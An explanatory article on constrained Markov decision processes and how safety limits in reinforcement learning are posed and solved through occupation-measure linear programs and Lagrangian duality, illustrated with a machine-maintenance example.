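# Constrained Markov decision processes and stochastic dominance constraints: how safety limits are formulated and solved

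## What is a constrained Markov decision process?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions in an uncertain environment, where the goal is to make one quantity as large as possible while keeping others within set limits. For example, a wireless network controller should send as much data as it can while keeping average connectivity above a target rate (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*). CMDPs came from operations research, the applied mathematics of running factories, fleets and networks, and Altman (1999) set out their theory in the book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, later adopted the model to express safety requirements. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) proposed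 it as the field's main formalism for that purpose in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) describe it as the prevalent one in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*.

### States, actions, policies and returns

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has a reward but no limits. It has a set of states and a set of actions available in each state. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance that the next state is s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. The reward r(s,a) is the number the controller earns for taking action a in state s. The starting distribution ρ gives the probability of starting in each state.

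For example, a machine might be either normal or broken at each step. While it is normal, its operator can run it slowly, which gives a reward of 1 and never breaks it, or fast, which gives a reward of 2 but breaks it with probability 0.2. While it is broken, the reward is 0 and the only action is a repair, which succeeds with probability 0.5. Problems of this kind are among the oldest in the subject. Derman (1963), in *Optimal Replacement and Maintenance Under Markovian Deterioration with Probability Bounds on Failure*, studied a system that is inspected periodically and classified into one of finitely many states. He looked for the maintenance rule that maximizes the expected time between replacements, given upper bounds on the probability that a replacement comes about through certain undesirable states.

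A policy π is a rule giving the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. For the machine, a policy is determined by one number, the probability p of working fast when the machine is normal. The always-slow policy has p = 0, and the always-fast policy has p = 1.

Each run of the process produces an endless stream of rewards, and comparing policies means boiling that stream down to a number, the return. The discounted return multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Its expected value is

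J_r(π) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ].

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The long-run average return treats all steps alike:

J_r(π) = lim (1/T) · E[ r(s₀,a₀) + … + r(s_T₋₁,a_T₋₁) ] as T grows without bound.

Under some unusual policies, the long-run average does not converge. Haskell and Jain (2012), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, then use the pessimistic value, which is the lowest level to which the average keeps returning for a reward and the highest for a cost. The long-run average is the natural choice for a machine that runs for years. Discounting suits tasks that may stop at any moment, since 1 − γ can be read as the probability that the task ends at each step.

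Much of the literature also allows policies that depend on the whole history of a run. With finitely many states and actions and a discounted return, this gains nothing. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) shows that for any history-dependent policy, there is a policy that depends only on the current state and has the same expected reward and expected costs. The best policy under the limits may have to choose actions at random, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy.

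### Costs and limits

A CMDP adds cost functions c₁, …, c_m to the reward, and a limit d_i for each. The expected return of a cost, J_{c_i}(π), comes from the same formula as J_r(π) with c_i in place of r. The problem is then to

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_{c_i}(π) ≤ d_i for i = 1, …, m.

A policy is feasible if it meets every limit. A feasible policy may not exist. For example, if the machine starts out broken, the operator cannot meet a limit of zero on its discounted time in that state.

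Often a cost simply marks a bad condition, with the value 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. Its long-run average is then the share of time that the process spends in that state. For the machine, let c be 1 when it is broken and 0 when it is normal, and let d = 0.1, so that it may be broken at most 10% of the time. That completes the problem:

| State | Action | Reward r | Cost c | Next state |
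|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | slow | 1 | 0 | normal |
| normal | fast | 2 | 0 | normal with probability 0.8, broken with probability 0.2 |
| broken | repair | 0 | 1 | normal with probability 0.5, broken with probability 0.5 |

The operator wants the highest long-run average pay that keeps the long-run average of c at or below 0.1. At full speed the machine works for five steps on average before it breaks and then stands idle for two, so it is broken two sevenths of the time, or about 29%, which is above the limit. Working slowly keeps a normal machine normal for ever but earns only 1 per step. Kolesar (1967), in *Randomized Replacement Rules which Maximize the Expected Cycle Length of Equipment*, studied a similar problem: how to keep equipment in service as long as possible while limiting the probability that it fails in service. He showed that a simple randomised rule is optimal for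 equipment that ages.

When the return is discounted, the same limit must be rescaled. A cost of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99, so a limit of 10 on the discounted cost allows a cost of 1 at a tenth of the steps, with each step weighted by its discount factor.

Sign conventions differ between papers. A cost c is a quantity to keep low, while z is a safety measure to keep high. The simplest choice is z = −c, which in the machine example is 0 when the machine is normal and −1 when it is broken. Haskell and Jain use such a z because they compare its whole distribution with a benchmark. Lu and colleagues write their constraints as rewards that must stay above thresholds b_i. Multiplying both sides by −1 turns these into costs with upper limits.

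### What the average is taken over

The constraint J_c(π) ≤ d concerns an expectation, and an expectation pools a good deal that a safety engineer might prefer to keep apart.

A limit on the expected average cost averages over different runs, so some runs can exceed it. Suppose the operator tosses a biased coin on the first day and then works fast for ever with probability 0.35 and slowly for ever otherwise. The expected share of broken time is 0.35 × 2/7 = 10%, which meets the limit, but every run that draws the fast option has nearly three times the permitted share. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, studied a stricter requirement, that the average cost of the run itself stay below the limit with probability one. They found that the two requirements are equivalent for some classes of process but lead to different feasible and optimal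 policies for many others. The difference does not arise if the operator keeps to one fixed p, because the machine then repeats the same cycle of breakdown and repair, and every long run has the same share of broken time.

*On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) points out that when limits apply to expected frequencies, the only optimal policy can violate Bellman's principle of optimality, the principle that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the process has reached. This can happen when the process may settle into any of several separate groups of states, because the cost allowed in one group depends on the cost in the others, including those the process never entered in that run. Limits on the average within each run do not have this problem.

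It also combines costs across time steps. A 10% limit on downtime allows a machine to be down for one hour in every ten, but it also allows the machine to run for nine years and stand idle for the tenth. Under discounting, later steps count for less, so a cost that arrives late enough hardly matters. Averaging is unsuitable for some quantities. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque in a robot's joints, where exceeding the limit once can do irreversible damage, so the limit must hold at every step.

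Finally, it pools starting states. Szepesvári has a small example, restated here with costs. A run begins in state L with probability β and in state R otherwise. In L the controller may stay, which brings nothing, or move to R, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. A step in R brings a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, in other words a credit. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step matters, and the expected cost may be at most 0. If the controller moves with probability q, the expected cost is βq − (1 − β), and the limit therefore allows q up to (1 − β)/β. When half the runs begin in L, the controller can always move. When 80% of them do, it can move only a quarter of the time, and when all of them do, never. Credit from the runs that begin in R offsets the cost of those that begin in L. So the best policy depends on ρ, whereas an ordinary MDP has a policy that is best from every starting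 state at once. (The machine's long-run average does not depend on its first state, which is one reason to use it for worked examples.)

### Why a limit and not a penalty

Designers could instead subtract a penalty from the reward, choosing a weight w and maximising J_r(π) − w·J_c(π). This is an ordinary MDP with reward r − w·c, so it needs no new theory, but w is hard to choose. A plant manager can specify "broken at most 10% of the time" before anyone has built a model. The weight has to be in units of reward per broken step, and the 10% limit does not determine its value.

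Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make this case for deep learning in general in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*. They argue that a limit has the same units as the quantity it limits, while a penalty coefficient has no meaning on its own and seldom carries over from one task to the next. In one example, the aim is a neural network with half of its parameters switched off. Finding a coefficient that roughly achieved this took seven full training runs, two to bracket the answer and five to narrow it down. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They concede that a finer search might well find a coefficient that gives 70%. But overshooting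 reduced accuracy, to 74% for the coefficient that met the requirement most closely, compared with 84% for a method that worked with the limit directly.

Ray and colleagues raise the same objection for reinforcement learning. Before they run the algorithm, designers cannot work out which weight will give the safety level they want, or check that it does. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the weight is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. Ray and colleagues also point out that a fixed weight does nothing to keep behaviour safe during training, even if it eventually leads to a safe policy. They acknowledge that a CMDP does not by itself provide a way to do this either.

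Operations researchers had used limits for much the same reason decades earlier. *Probability Bounds in Replacement Policies for Markov Systems* considers equipment whose precise operating costs are unknown, except that a failure costs orders of magnitude more than a replacement. The method bounds the hazard and maximises the expected time between replacements. A sensitivity analysis then gives the range of costs for which ordinary cost minimisation would have led to the same policy. A limit therefore does imply a price (the Lagrange multiplier), but it is calculated rather than specified in advance. *20/30 Hindsight* (Wang and Zaniewski, 1996) describes a practical example, a system that Arizona's transportation department launched in the early 1980s. It uses a Markov model of pavement deterioration to minimise the cost of keeping the state's highways at specified standards.

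A loosened requirement is also easier to notice when it is written as an explicit limit. Raising the machine's limit from 10% to 15% visibly changes the problem, and somebody will have to defend the change. Lowering w may have the same effect but, as Ramirez and colleagues point out, can pass for routine tuning.

A limit is not always the right choice. Ramirez and colleagues themselves recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold, where a hard limit would be stricter than the problem warrants. Someone still has to choose d and write a cost function that captures the harm. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning ask why designers who cannot be trusted to specify a reward correctly would do better with a cost. Ray and colleagues reply that the techniques for learning rewards from human data also work for costs. They also conjecture that costs transfer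 better between tasks, since a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for the next.

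## How is the problem solved when the model is known?

A CMDP with known transition probabilities, rewards and costs can be rewritten as a linear program, a problem of maximizing a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. General methods for solving linear programs have existed since George Dantzig developed the simplex method in 1947.

The conversion uses shares of time as the unknowns instead of the policy's probabilities. If the operator works fast with probability p, the long-run average reward is (1 + p)/(1 + 0.4p) and the share of time the machine is broken is 0.4p/(1 + 0.4p). Neither is linear in p, and with more states the formulas become ratios of long polynomials. But both are linear in the shares of time that the machine spends on slow work, fast work and repair, so it is easier to solve for those shares first and then work out the policy from them.

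### Occupation measures

The occupation measure x(s,a) of a policy is the expected share of time that the process spends in state s taking action a. For a long-run average, this is the ordinary share of steps. For a discounted return, step t has weight (1 − γ)γ^t, so

x(s,a) = (1 − γ) · [ Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ].

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1.

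The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the pair's probability times its reward. Adding up the steps with their weights gives

(1 − γ) J_r(π) = Σ r(s,a) x(s,a),

where the sum runs over all pairs. For the long-run average the factor 1 − γ drops out. The same formula holds for every cost, with c_i in place of r. Reward and costs are therefore linear in x.

Some shares are impossible. The machine cannot spend half its time on fast work and never be broken, for example. The possible ones satisfy a flow-balance equation for each state. In the discounted case, a visit to s is either the start of a run, which contributes (1 − γ)ρ(s), or follows a visit to some other pair one step earlier, which contributes that pair's share times the transition probability, discounted once more:

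Σ_a x(s,a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′) for every state s.

In the long-run average case, the start no longer matters and the process must enter each state as often as it leaves it:

Σ_a x(s,a) = Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′) for every state s, and Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) = 1.

Given shares that satisfy these equations, the policy follows by division:

π(a|s) = x(s,a) / Σ_b x(s,b).

If the denominator is zero, the discounted process never visits the state, and any action will do.

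*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that, in the discounted case, this policy produces the shares it was computed from. Any policy, even one that depends on the whole history, has shares x, and the division above turns them into a policy π. Substituting π into the balance equations leaves one linear equation per state, with the total share of each state as the unknowns. Because γ is less than 1, these equations have exactly one solution. The state shares of the original policy and of π both solve them, so they must be equal. Letting a policy depend on history therefore makes no new shares possible in the discounted case.

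### The linear program

The long-run average problem is now to choose numbers x(s,a) ≥ 0 that

maximise Σ r(s,a) x(s,a)

subject to the balance equations, Σ x(s,a) = 1, and Σ c_i(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ d_i for i = 1, …, m.

For a discounted problem, the discounted balance equations replace the average ones and the limits become (1 − γ)d_i. The condition that the shares add up to 1 is then unnecessary, because it follows from summing the balance equations over all states.

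*Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2013) gives the average version for unichain processes. A process is unichain if, under each deterministic policy, it ends up and stays in the same group of states wherever it starts. The machine is unichain. Under the always-slow policy it ends up normal for ever, and under the always-fast policy it keeps moving back and forth between its two states.

For the machine, write q for the share of time spent on fast work, b for the broken share and w for the share spent on slow work. A broken machine stays broken with probability 0.5 and fast work breaks it with probability 0.2, so the balance equation for the broken state is

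b = 0.2q + 0.5b, which gives b = 0.4q.

The balance equation for the normal state adds nothing new. Since the shares sum to 1, w = 1 − 1.4q, and the average reward is

1 · w + 2 · q = 1 + 0.6q.

The reward rises with q, so the operator should work fast as much as the limit allows. The limit b ≤ 0.1 means 0.4q ≤ 0.1, so the best q is 0.25. The machine is then broken 10% of the time and does slow work 65% of the time, for an average reward of 1.15. When the machine is normal, the operator should work fast with probability 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.65) = 5/18, or about 27.8%.

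| Policy | Slow work | Fast work | Broken | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Best under the limit | 65% | 25% | 10% | 1.15 |
| Always fast | 0% | 71.4% | 28.6% | 1.43 |

Each additional percentage point of permitted downtime allows 2.5 percentage points more fast work and raises the reward by 0.015, so the Lagrange multiplier on the downtime limit is 1.5.

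### Why the best policy usually randomises

The shares that satisfy the balance equations form a polytope, a flat-sided shape in as many dimensions as there are pairs, and a linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. Kallenberg (1983), in *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems*, proved that the corners correspond exactly to the deterministic policies when every deterministic policy keeps the process moving among all the states. In the proof, N states give N balance equations, plus the condition that the shares sum to 1. One balance equation follows from the others, so at most N equations are independent. A corner has no more nonzero shares than there are independent equations, so it has at most N. Since every state has a positive share, each state must have exactly one nonzero share, which means the policy takes one action there. An ordinary MDP of this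 kind therefore has a deterministic optimal policy.

A limit that cuts through the polytope creates new corners. The machine's polytope is a line segment from the always-slow policy to the always-fast one. The 10% limit cuts the segment at 35% of its length, and the optimum is at the cut. If the limit were 30%, it would miss the segment and the operator could work fast all the time. So randomising is necessary only when a limit binds and does not pass through one of the original corners.

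The same counting bounds how much randomisation is needed. Each binding limit adds one equation, which allows one more nonzero share. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that unichain processes with K limits on long-run average costs never need randomisation in more than K states. A plant with a thousand states and two limits therefore needs random choices in at most two states. *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994) extends the bound to processes with infinitely many states, provided the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

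A policy that randomises in one state may still do so infinitely often, once at each visit. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* describes an alternative for discounted problems, in which the policy may change over time and the number of constraints limits the amount of randomisation along any single run.

*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies* shows that, with one constraint, a nonrandomised policy of a round-robin type is also optimal, so the operator does not need the coin. The operator could instead count the steps on which the machine is normal and work fast on 5 out of every 18. Those five fast steps cause one breakdown on average, which takes two steps to repair. On average, every 20 steps then include 13 slow, 5 fast and 2 broken steps, the same shares as before. The operator has to keep a count, though, so the action no longer depends on the state alone.

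### Mixtures of deterministic policies

Policies that behave very differently can have the same occupation measure. The single coin toss on the first day, which commits the operator to fast work for ever with probability 0.35, gives expected shares of 25% fast work, 10% broken and 65% slow work. The policy that works fast with probability 5/18 at each normal step gives the same shares. Both policies therefore correspond to the same solution of the linear program, which contains only expected shares. But only the 5/18 policy keeps every long run within the limit, so the division formula is the better choice here for an engineer who cares about individual runs.

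For J constraints, a mixture of at most J + 1 deterministic policies is enough. With one constraint, the optimum lies on an edge of the original polytope, between two corners. With two, it lies at worst on a two-dimensional face, where every point is a mixture of at most three corners. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, proved the result for a broad class of processes with undiscounted total costs, which can have infinitely many states and end on reaching a final state. Discounted problems are a special case, since discounting is equivalent to a fixed chance of ending at each step.

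The theorem requires the objective, written as a cost to minimise, and the constrained costs to be nonnegative. Some feasible policy must have a finite objective, and any policy whose expected running time is infinite must have an infinite total for at least one of these costs. The theorem also requires a compact set of actions and some continuity, which hold automatically when states and actions are finite in number. Even then, some optimal policies may not be mixtures of this kind. In one of the paper's examples, the objective is zero everywhere, so every feasible policy is optimal, and the limit on the expected cost is 3. Every deterministic policy that ends in finite expected time has an expected cost of 2.5, but one randomised policy's is exactly 3, so no mixture of those deterministic policies can reproduce its occupation measure. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, by Denardo,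 Feinberg and Rothblum, examines more generally which randomised policies can be split into simpler ones.

### Why the starting distribution matters

In a discounted problem, the starting distribution ρ appears in the balance equations, so changing ρ moves the polytope. When there is a safety limit, the best policy can depend on ρ.

The discounted version of the machine problem shows this. Let γ = 0.99 and let the limit again be 10% of discounted time. If the machine starts normal, the balance equation for the broken state gives b = 0.392q, and the best policy is to work fast with probability 28.3%. If it starts broken, the first repair uses up some of the allowance, and the probability falls to 22.7%. An operator who used the policy computed for a normal start on a machine that started broken would exceed the limit.

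In *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Tercan and Ozay point out that the program has to be solved again whenever the starting distribution changes, which may be too slow for a system already in operation. They derive three upper bounds on the best value under a new distribution. The tightest in their experiments needs only the solution for the old distribution, including its Lagrange multipliers. Because this bound is linear in the new distribution, it also gives a simple test of whether the old policy is still good enough. The loosest requires solving one problem for every possible starting state and another for the uniform distribution, which in a large process is too much computation for a bound meant to avoid solving the program again.

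That last bound relies on the optimal value being a concave function of the starting distribution. The optimal value for a random starting state is at least the average of the optimal values for each state as the only starting point, weighted by the states' probabilities. The two-state example with L and R shows why. When 80% of runs start in L, the best value is 0.4. If runs from L and runs from R each had to meet the limit separately, the best values would be 0 and 1, for an average of only 0.2.

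### Processes that can settle in separate places

The average program above can fail if the process is not unichain. Kallenberg's survey gives an example with three states. From state 1, the controller moves to state 2 or state 3. State 2 gives a reward of 1 per step, and the process never leaves it. State 3 gives no reward, and the controller can stay there or move to state 2. A quarter of runs start in state 1, three sixteenths in state 2 and nine sixteenths in state 3. The expected share of time in state 2 must be between a quarter and a half.

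A policy that depends only on the current state cannot make exactly half of the runs end up in state 2. If it leaves state 3 with positive probability, it eventually leaves in every run, so all runs end up in state 2, which breaks the limit. If it never leaves state 3, only the runs that start in states 1 and 2 can end up in state 2, and these make up at most 7/16 of all runs. The optimal policy also depends on the time step. It leaves state 3 with probability 1/9 on the first step and never afterwards, which adds the remaining 1/16.

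A larger linear program, with a second set of variables, still finds the optimal value in such cases, but constructing the policy is harder. Kallenberg gives an algorithm but calls it unattractive in practice because it runs through all the deterministic policies. He also gives conditions under which a policy that depends only on the current state is good enough. Checking whether a process is unichain is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. In many applications, though, the structure makes the answer obvious, as it does for the machine.

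### If the policy has to be deterministic

Random choices can be hard to justify to the people they affect. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the example of a website that rolls a die to decide what each customer sees, and mentions autonomous driving as another case where randomness would reduce accountability and explainability. Using pseudorandom numbers from a recorded seed would make the behaviour reproducible but not explainable.

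Ruling out randomisation can greatly reduce performance. The machine's only feasible deterministic policy is to always run slowly, so the operator loses the whole gain from 1.00 to 1.15. In general, the loss can be as large as the difference between the best and the worst policy.

Allowing only deterministic policies also makes the problem much harder to solve. The linear program can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* shows that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. The proof uses the classic puzzle of deciding whether a round trip along one-way roads can visit every town in a given set exactly once.

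*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a version of the argument in which even deciding whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard. Towns are states and roads are actions. The controller starts in a chosen town and earns 1 each time it leaves that town. A deterministic policy that returns there every k steps has a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ^k), and one that never returns has a return of 1. With N towns, an upper and a lower bound can constrain the return to exactly 1/(1 − γ^N). Only a round trip of length N satisfies both constraints, and such a trip must visit every town once. With four towns and γ = 1/2, for example, the return has to be 16/15, while a three-town loop gives 8/7. A randomised policy may be able to achieve 16/15 by combining a shorter loop with a route that never returns, so finding a feasible randomised policy doesn't establish whether the round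 trip exists.

The linear program requires the reward and all the costs to share one discount factor. If the factors differ, no single occupation measure gives the discounted reward and all the discounted costs. According to the same post, Feinberg showed in 2000 that even deciding whether any randomised policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard once there are enough constraints with distinct factors.

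Some hard variants can be solved approximately. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* adds a budget to the state and lets the controller choose how much of it to pass to each possible next state. Computing the best division exactly is as hard as the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Rounding the budgets to a suitable grid makes the computation fast for processes with finitely many states and actions, but introduces a small error.

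### How the method developed

Linear programs for MDPs appeared in 1960, in separate papers by D'Epenoux for discounted rewards and by De Ghellinck and Manne for long-run averages. Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre, in *The Linear Programming Approach*, note that the first papers started from the optimality equations, whose unknowns are the values of the states, rather than from occupation measures. They rewrote these equations as linear inequalities. The program in terms of shares is the dual of the resulting program, meaning a second linear program built from the same numbers and with the same optimal value.

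For an unconstrained problem, either version works, as do other methods, but constraints made the version with shares indispensable. Derman devoted a chapter of a 1970 book to "state-action frequencies and problems with constraints", which Kallenberg regards as the starting point for the subject. Derman showed that in the unichain case a feasible constrained problem has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. For the general case, Derman and Veinott proposed an iterative method in 1972 because they lacked a description of the polytope that would let them apply the simplex method directly. Hordijk and Kallenberg later supplied that description, so a single linear program was enough. In a 1983 monograph, Kallenberg named solving constrained problems as one of the main advantages of linear programming and knew of no other technique that could solve them.

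Borkar then extended the idea to infinite state spaces. In *Convex Analytic Methods in Markov Decision Processes*, he describes the approach as recasting a problem that unfolds over time as the static problem of choosing a point in a convex set of measures. The set is infinite-dimensional, but much of the reasoning about corners and linear objectives still applies. Haskell and Jain later built on this version for their dominance constraints. Borkar lists the ability to handle constraints on secondary costs among the approach's main attractions, since traditional dynamic programming, which works backwards from the value of each state, handles them awkwardly or not at all.

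Altman's 1999 book brought this work together for discounted and average costs. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) had shown how to compute the value of a problem with infinitely many states from finite approximations. Unlike most earlier methods of this kind, it did not require a Slater-type condition, which says that some policy meets the limits with room to spare. The paper also gives a separate linear program that directly computes optimal mixtures of deterministic policies.

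### What the linear program requires

The transition probabilities are coefficients in the balance equations, so errors in them lead to errors in the policy. Suppose fast work actually breaks the machine with probability 0.3, not the 0.2 assumed in the model. An operator who follows the policy computed from the model and works fast with probability 5/18 will then find the machine broken 14.3% of the time, above the 10% limit. The solution does not reveal this risk because the program treats the model as exact. Since the optimum is right at the limit, any underestimate of the breakdown rate leads to a violation.

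The other requirement is a manageable number of states. The program has one variable for every state-action pair and one equation for every state. It is easy to solve for one machine, which has three pairs, but twenty such machines under a joint limit on downtime have about a million combined states and 3.5 billion combined pairs. Describing a system in more detail multiplies the states in the same way.

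Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, say that the linear program has so many constraints that it is challenging to solve even for small sets of states and actions. Their method also needs a known model, but it handles the dynamics and the limits separately. It alternates between solving an MDP with an added quadratic term and moving the result to the nearest point that satisfies the limits, until the two results agree. On two benchmark problems, it quickly reached solutions of medium accuracy and compared well with competing methods. If no policy can meet the limits, it detects this and returns one that violates them as little as possible. It still stores a number for every state-action pair, so it can't handle a robot that sees through a camera.

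## What do Lagrange multipliers add, and when do they fail?

Lagrange multipliers turn a CMDP back into an ordinary MDP, and reinforcement learning has methods for ordinary MDPs that need neither a known model nor a number for every state-action pair. The idea is to charge for the cost instead of limiting it. For a price λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian of a policy is

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d).

L falls by λ for each unit by which a policy exceeds the limit and rises by λ for each unit by which it stays below. With several limits, each has its own multiplier, and the resulting terms are added together. For a long-run average, L is the average of the reward r − λc, plus the constant λd. So a fixed λ acts as a penalty weight, and finding the policy that maximizes L is an ordinary MDP problem.

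The dual function is the best value that any policy can reach at a given price:

D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ).

D(λ) is never below the best value of the constrained problem. A feasible policy has J_c(π) ≤ d, so its penalty is zero or negative, and its Lagrangian is at least its reward. This bound, called weak duality, holds for any constrained problem, and every choice of multipliers gives an upper bound on the optimum (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). The tightest bound is the lowest value of D. Finding it is a convex problem, because each policy's Lagrangian is a straight line in λ and the maximum of a set of lines is convex. The difference between this lowest value and the best constrained value is the duality gap.

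### The dual function of the machine

An ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, so we only need to compare always running the machine slow with always running it fast. If it always runs slow, the machine earns 1 and is never broken, which gives 1 + 0.1λ under the 10% limit. If it always runs fast, it earns 10/7 and is broken two sevenths of the time, which gives 10/7 − (2/7)λ + 0.1λ.

| Price λ | Always slow | Always fast | D(λ) |
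|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 1.5 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.06 | 1.20 |

D is lowest at λ = 1.5, where it equals 1.15, the same value that the linear program gave. The two policies tie there because the extra reward of 1 for working fast equals the expected loss from breakdowns. A breakdown takes two steps to repair on average, and each step loses the reward of 1 that slow work would have earned and incurs a penalty of 1.5, for an average total loss of 5. Fast work causes a breakdown with probability 0.2, so the expected loss is 1.

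The multiplier is also the reward gained per unit of loosened limit, which economists call a shadow price. For limits d between 0 and 2/7, the machine's best average reward is V(d) = 1 + 1.5d. Above 2/7 the operator can always work fast, so V stays at 10/7 and loosening the limit further adds no reward. With a limit of 30%, for example, D is lowest at λ = 0. A plant manager can therefore use the multiplier to estimate the effect of a small change in the limit, but the estimate can be wrong for a large one.

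### Two proofs that the gap is zero

The machine's gap is zero because its linear program has a dual with the same optimal value. For a unichain process, this dual has an unknown h(s) for each balance equation, an unknown g for the condition that the shares sum to 1, and λ for the limit:

minimise g + λd, subject to λ ≥ 0 and

g + h(s) ≥ r(s,a) − λc(s,a) + Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) h(s′) for every pair (s,a).

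With λ held fixed, this is the standard linear program for the values of an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. The smallest possible g is then the best average of r − λc, so g + λd equals D(λ). Minimising over λ as well gives the minimum of D. A linear program that has an optimal solution has the same optimal value as its dual, so the duality gap is zero. For the machine, all three inequalities hold with equality when λ = 1.5, g = 1, h(broken) = 0 and h(normal) = 5, which is again the loss from a breakdown. The objective g + 0.1λ is then 1.15.

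With finitely many states and actions, this proof requires only that a feasible policy exist. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves that the gap is also zero for a broader class of average-reward problems, in which some policy can get from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. Altman showed in 1998 that, under suitable conditions, the same holds for total costs when the set of states is countably infinite.

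*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) gives a different argument for problems with continuous variables, such as a robot's joint angles and torques. Textbook duality theorems assume a concave objective and convex costs, but a CMDP's objective and costs do not have these properties as functions of the policy. For example, the machine is broken 0% of the time at p = 0 and 28.6% at p = 1. Averaging the action probabilities of these two policies gives p = 0.5, where the machine is broken 16.7% of the time. A convex cost would be no higher than the average of the two, 14.3%.

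Their proof shows that the best value V(d) is a concave function of the limit d. Take two limits d₁ and d₂, with best policies π₁ and π₂, and mix the occupation measures of these policies in proportions μ and 1 − μ. The set of occupation measures is convex, so some policy has this mixture as its occupation measure. Reward and cost are linear in the measure, so the new policy earns μV(d₁) + (1 − μ)V(d₂) and its cost is at most μd₁ + (1 − μ)d₂. The best value at the mixed limit is at least as high as this policy's reward, so V is concave.

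Concavity closes the duality gap for a geometric reason. Suppose we plot V against the limit and lower a straight line of slope λ until it touches the curve from above. The line's height at the actual limit d is D(λ). If V is concave, the line touches the curve at d for some λ, and D(λ) equals V(d) for that λ. If the curve had a dent at d, every such line would touch the curve elsewhere and pass above it at d, so D(λ) would exceed V(d) for every λ.

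The theorem assumes discounted returns, bounded rewards and costs, and the Slater condition, which requires some policy to stay strictly below every limit. The machine satisfies this condition because it never breaks if it always runs slow. The condition keeps d away from the edge of the feasible range, where the curve can be vertical. For example, suppose a one-state problem has actions a between 0 and 1, with reward a, cost a², and a cost limit of 0. The best value is 0, but D(λ) is 1/(4λ) for large λ, which approaches 0 without reaching it, so no finite multiplier is optimal.

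### What remains true for neural networks

The proof allows every possible policy, while a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues call a class of policies ε-universal if, for any policy, the class contains one whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total in every state. They prove that the lowest value of the dual function for such a class is at most the true optimum and falls below it by no more than

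(B₀ + ‖λ‖₁ B) · ε/(1 − γ),

where B₀ bounds the reward, B bounds the costs and ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly tightened problem. With both bounds equal to 1, multipliers that sum to 1.5, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss is 2.5 on a return of at most 100. If no policy can meet the tightened limits, the multipliers are infinite and the bound is empty.

They illustrated this on a grid where an agent can reach its goal by a short route over an unsafe bridge or a longer one over a safe bridge, and must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they solved the Lagrangian problem exactly at each step, the gap effectively vanished. When they made groups of neighbouring cells share one action rule, the gap grew as the groups got larger, and with the largest groups the agent could not learn a successful policy.

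The theorem does not cover most networks in the literature. Paternain and colleagues concede that these networks are not universal in their sense, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Such a network cannot, for example, choose randomly between swerving left and swerving right without also giving some probability to driving straight ahead. A narrow class of policies can create a duality gap. If the machine's operator may use only deterministic policies, the dual function stays the same and its lowest value is still 1.15, but the best feasible policy earns 1.00.

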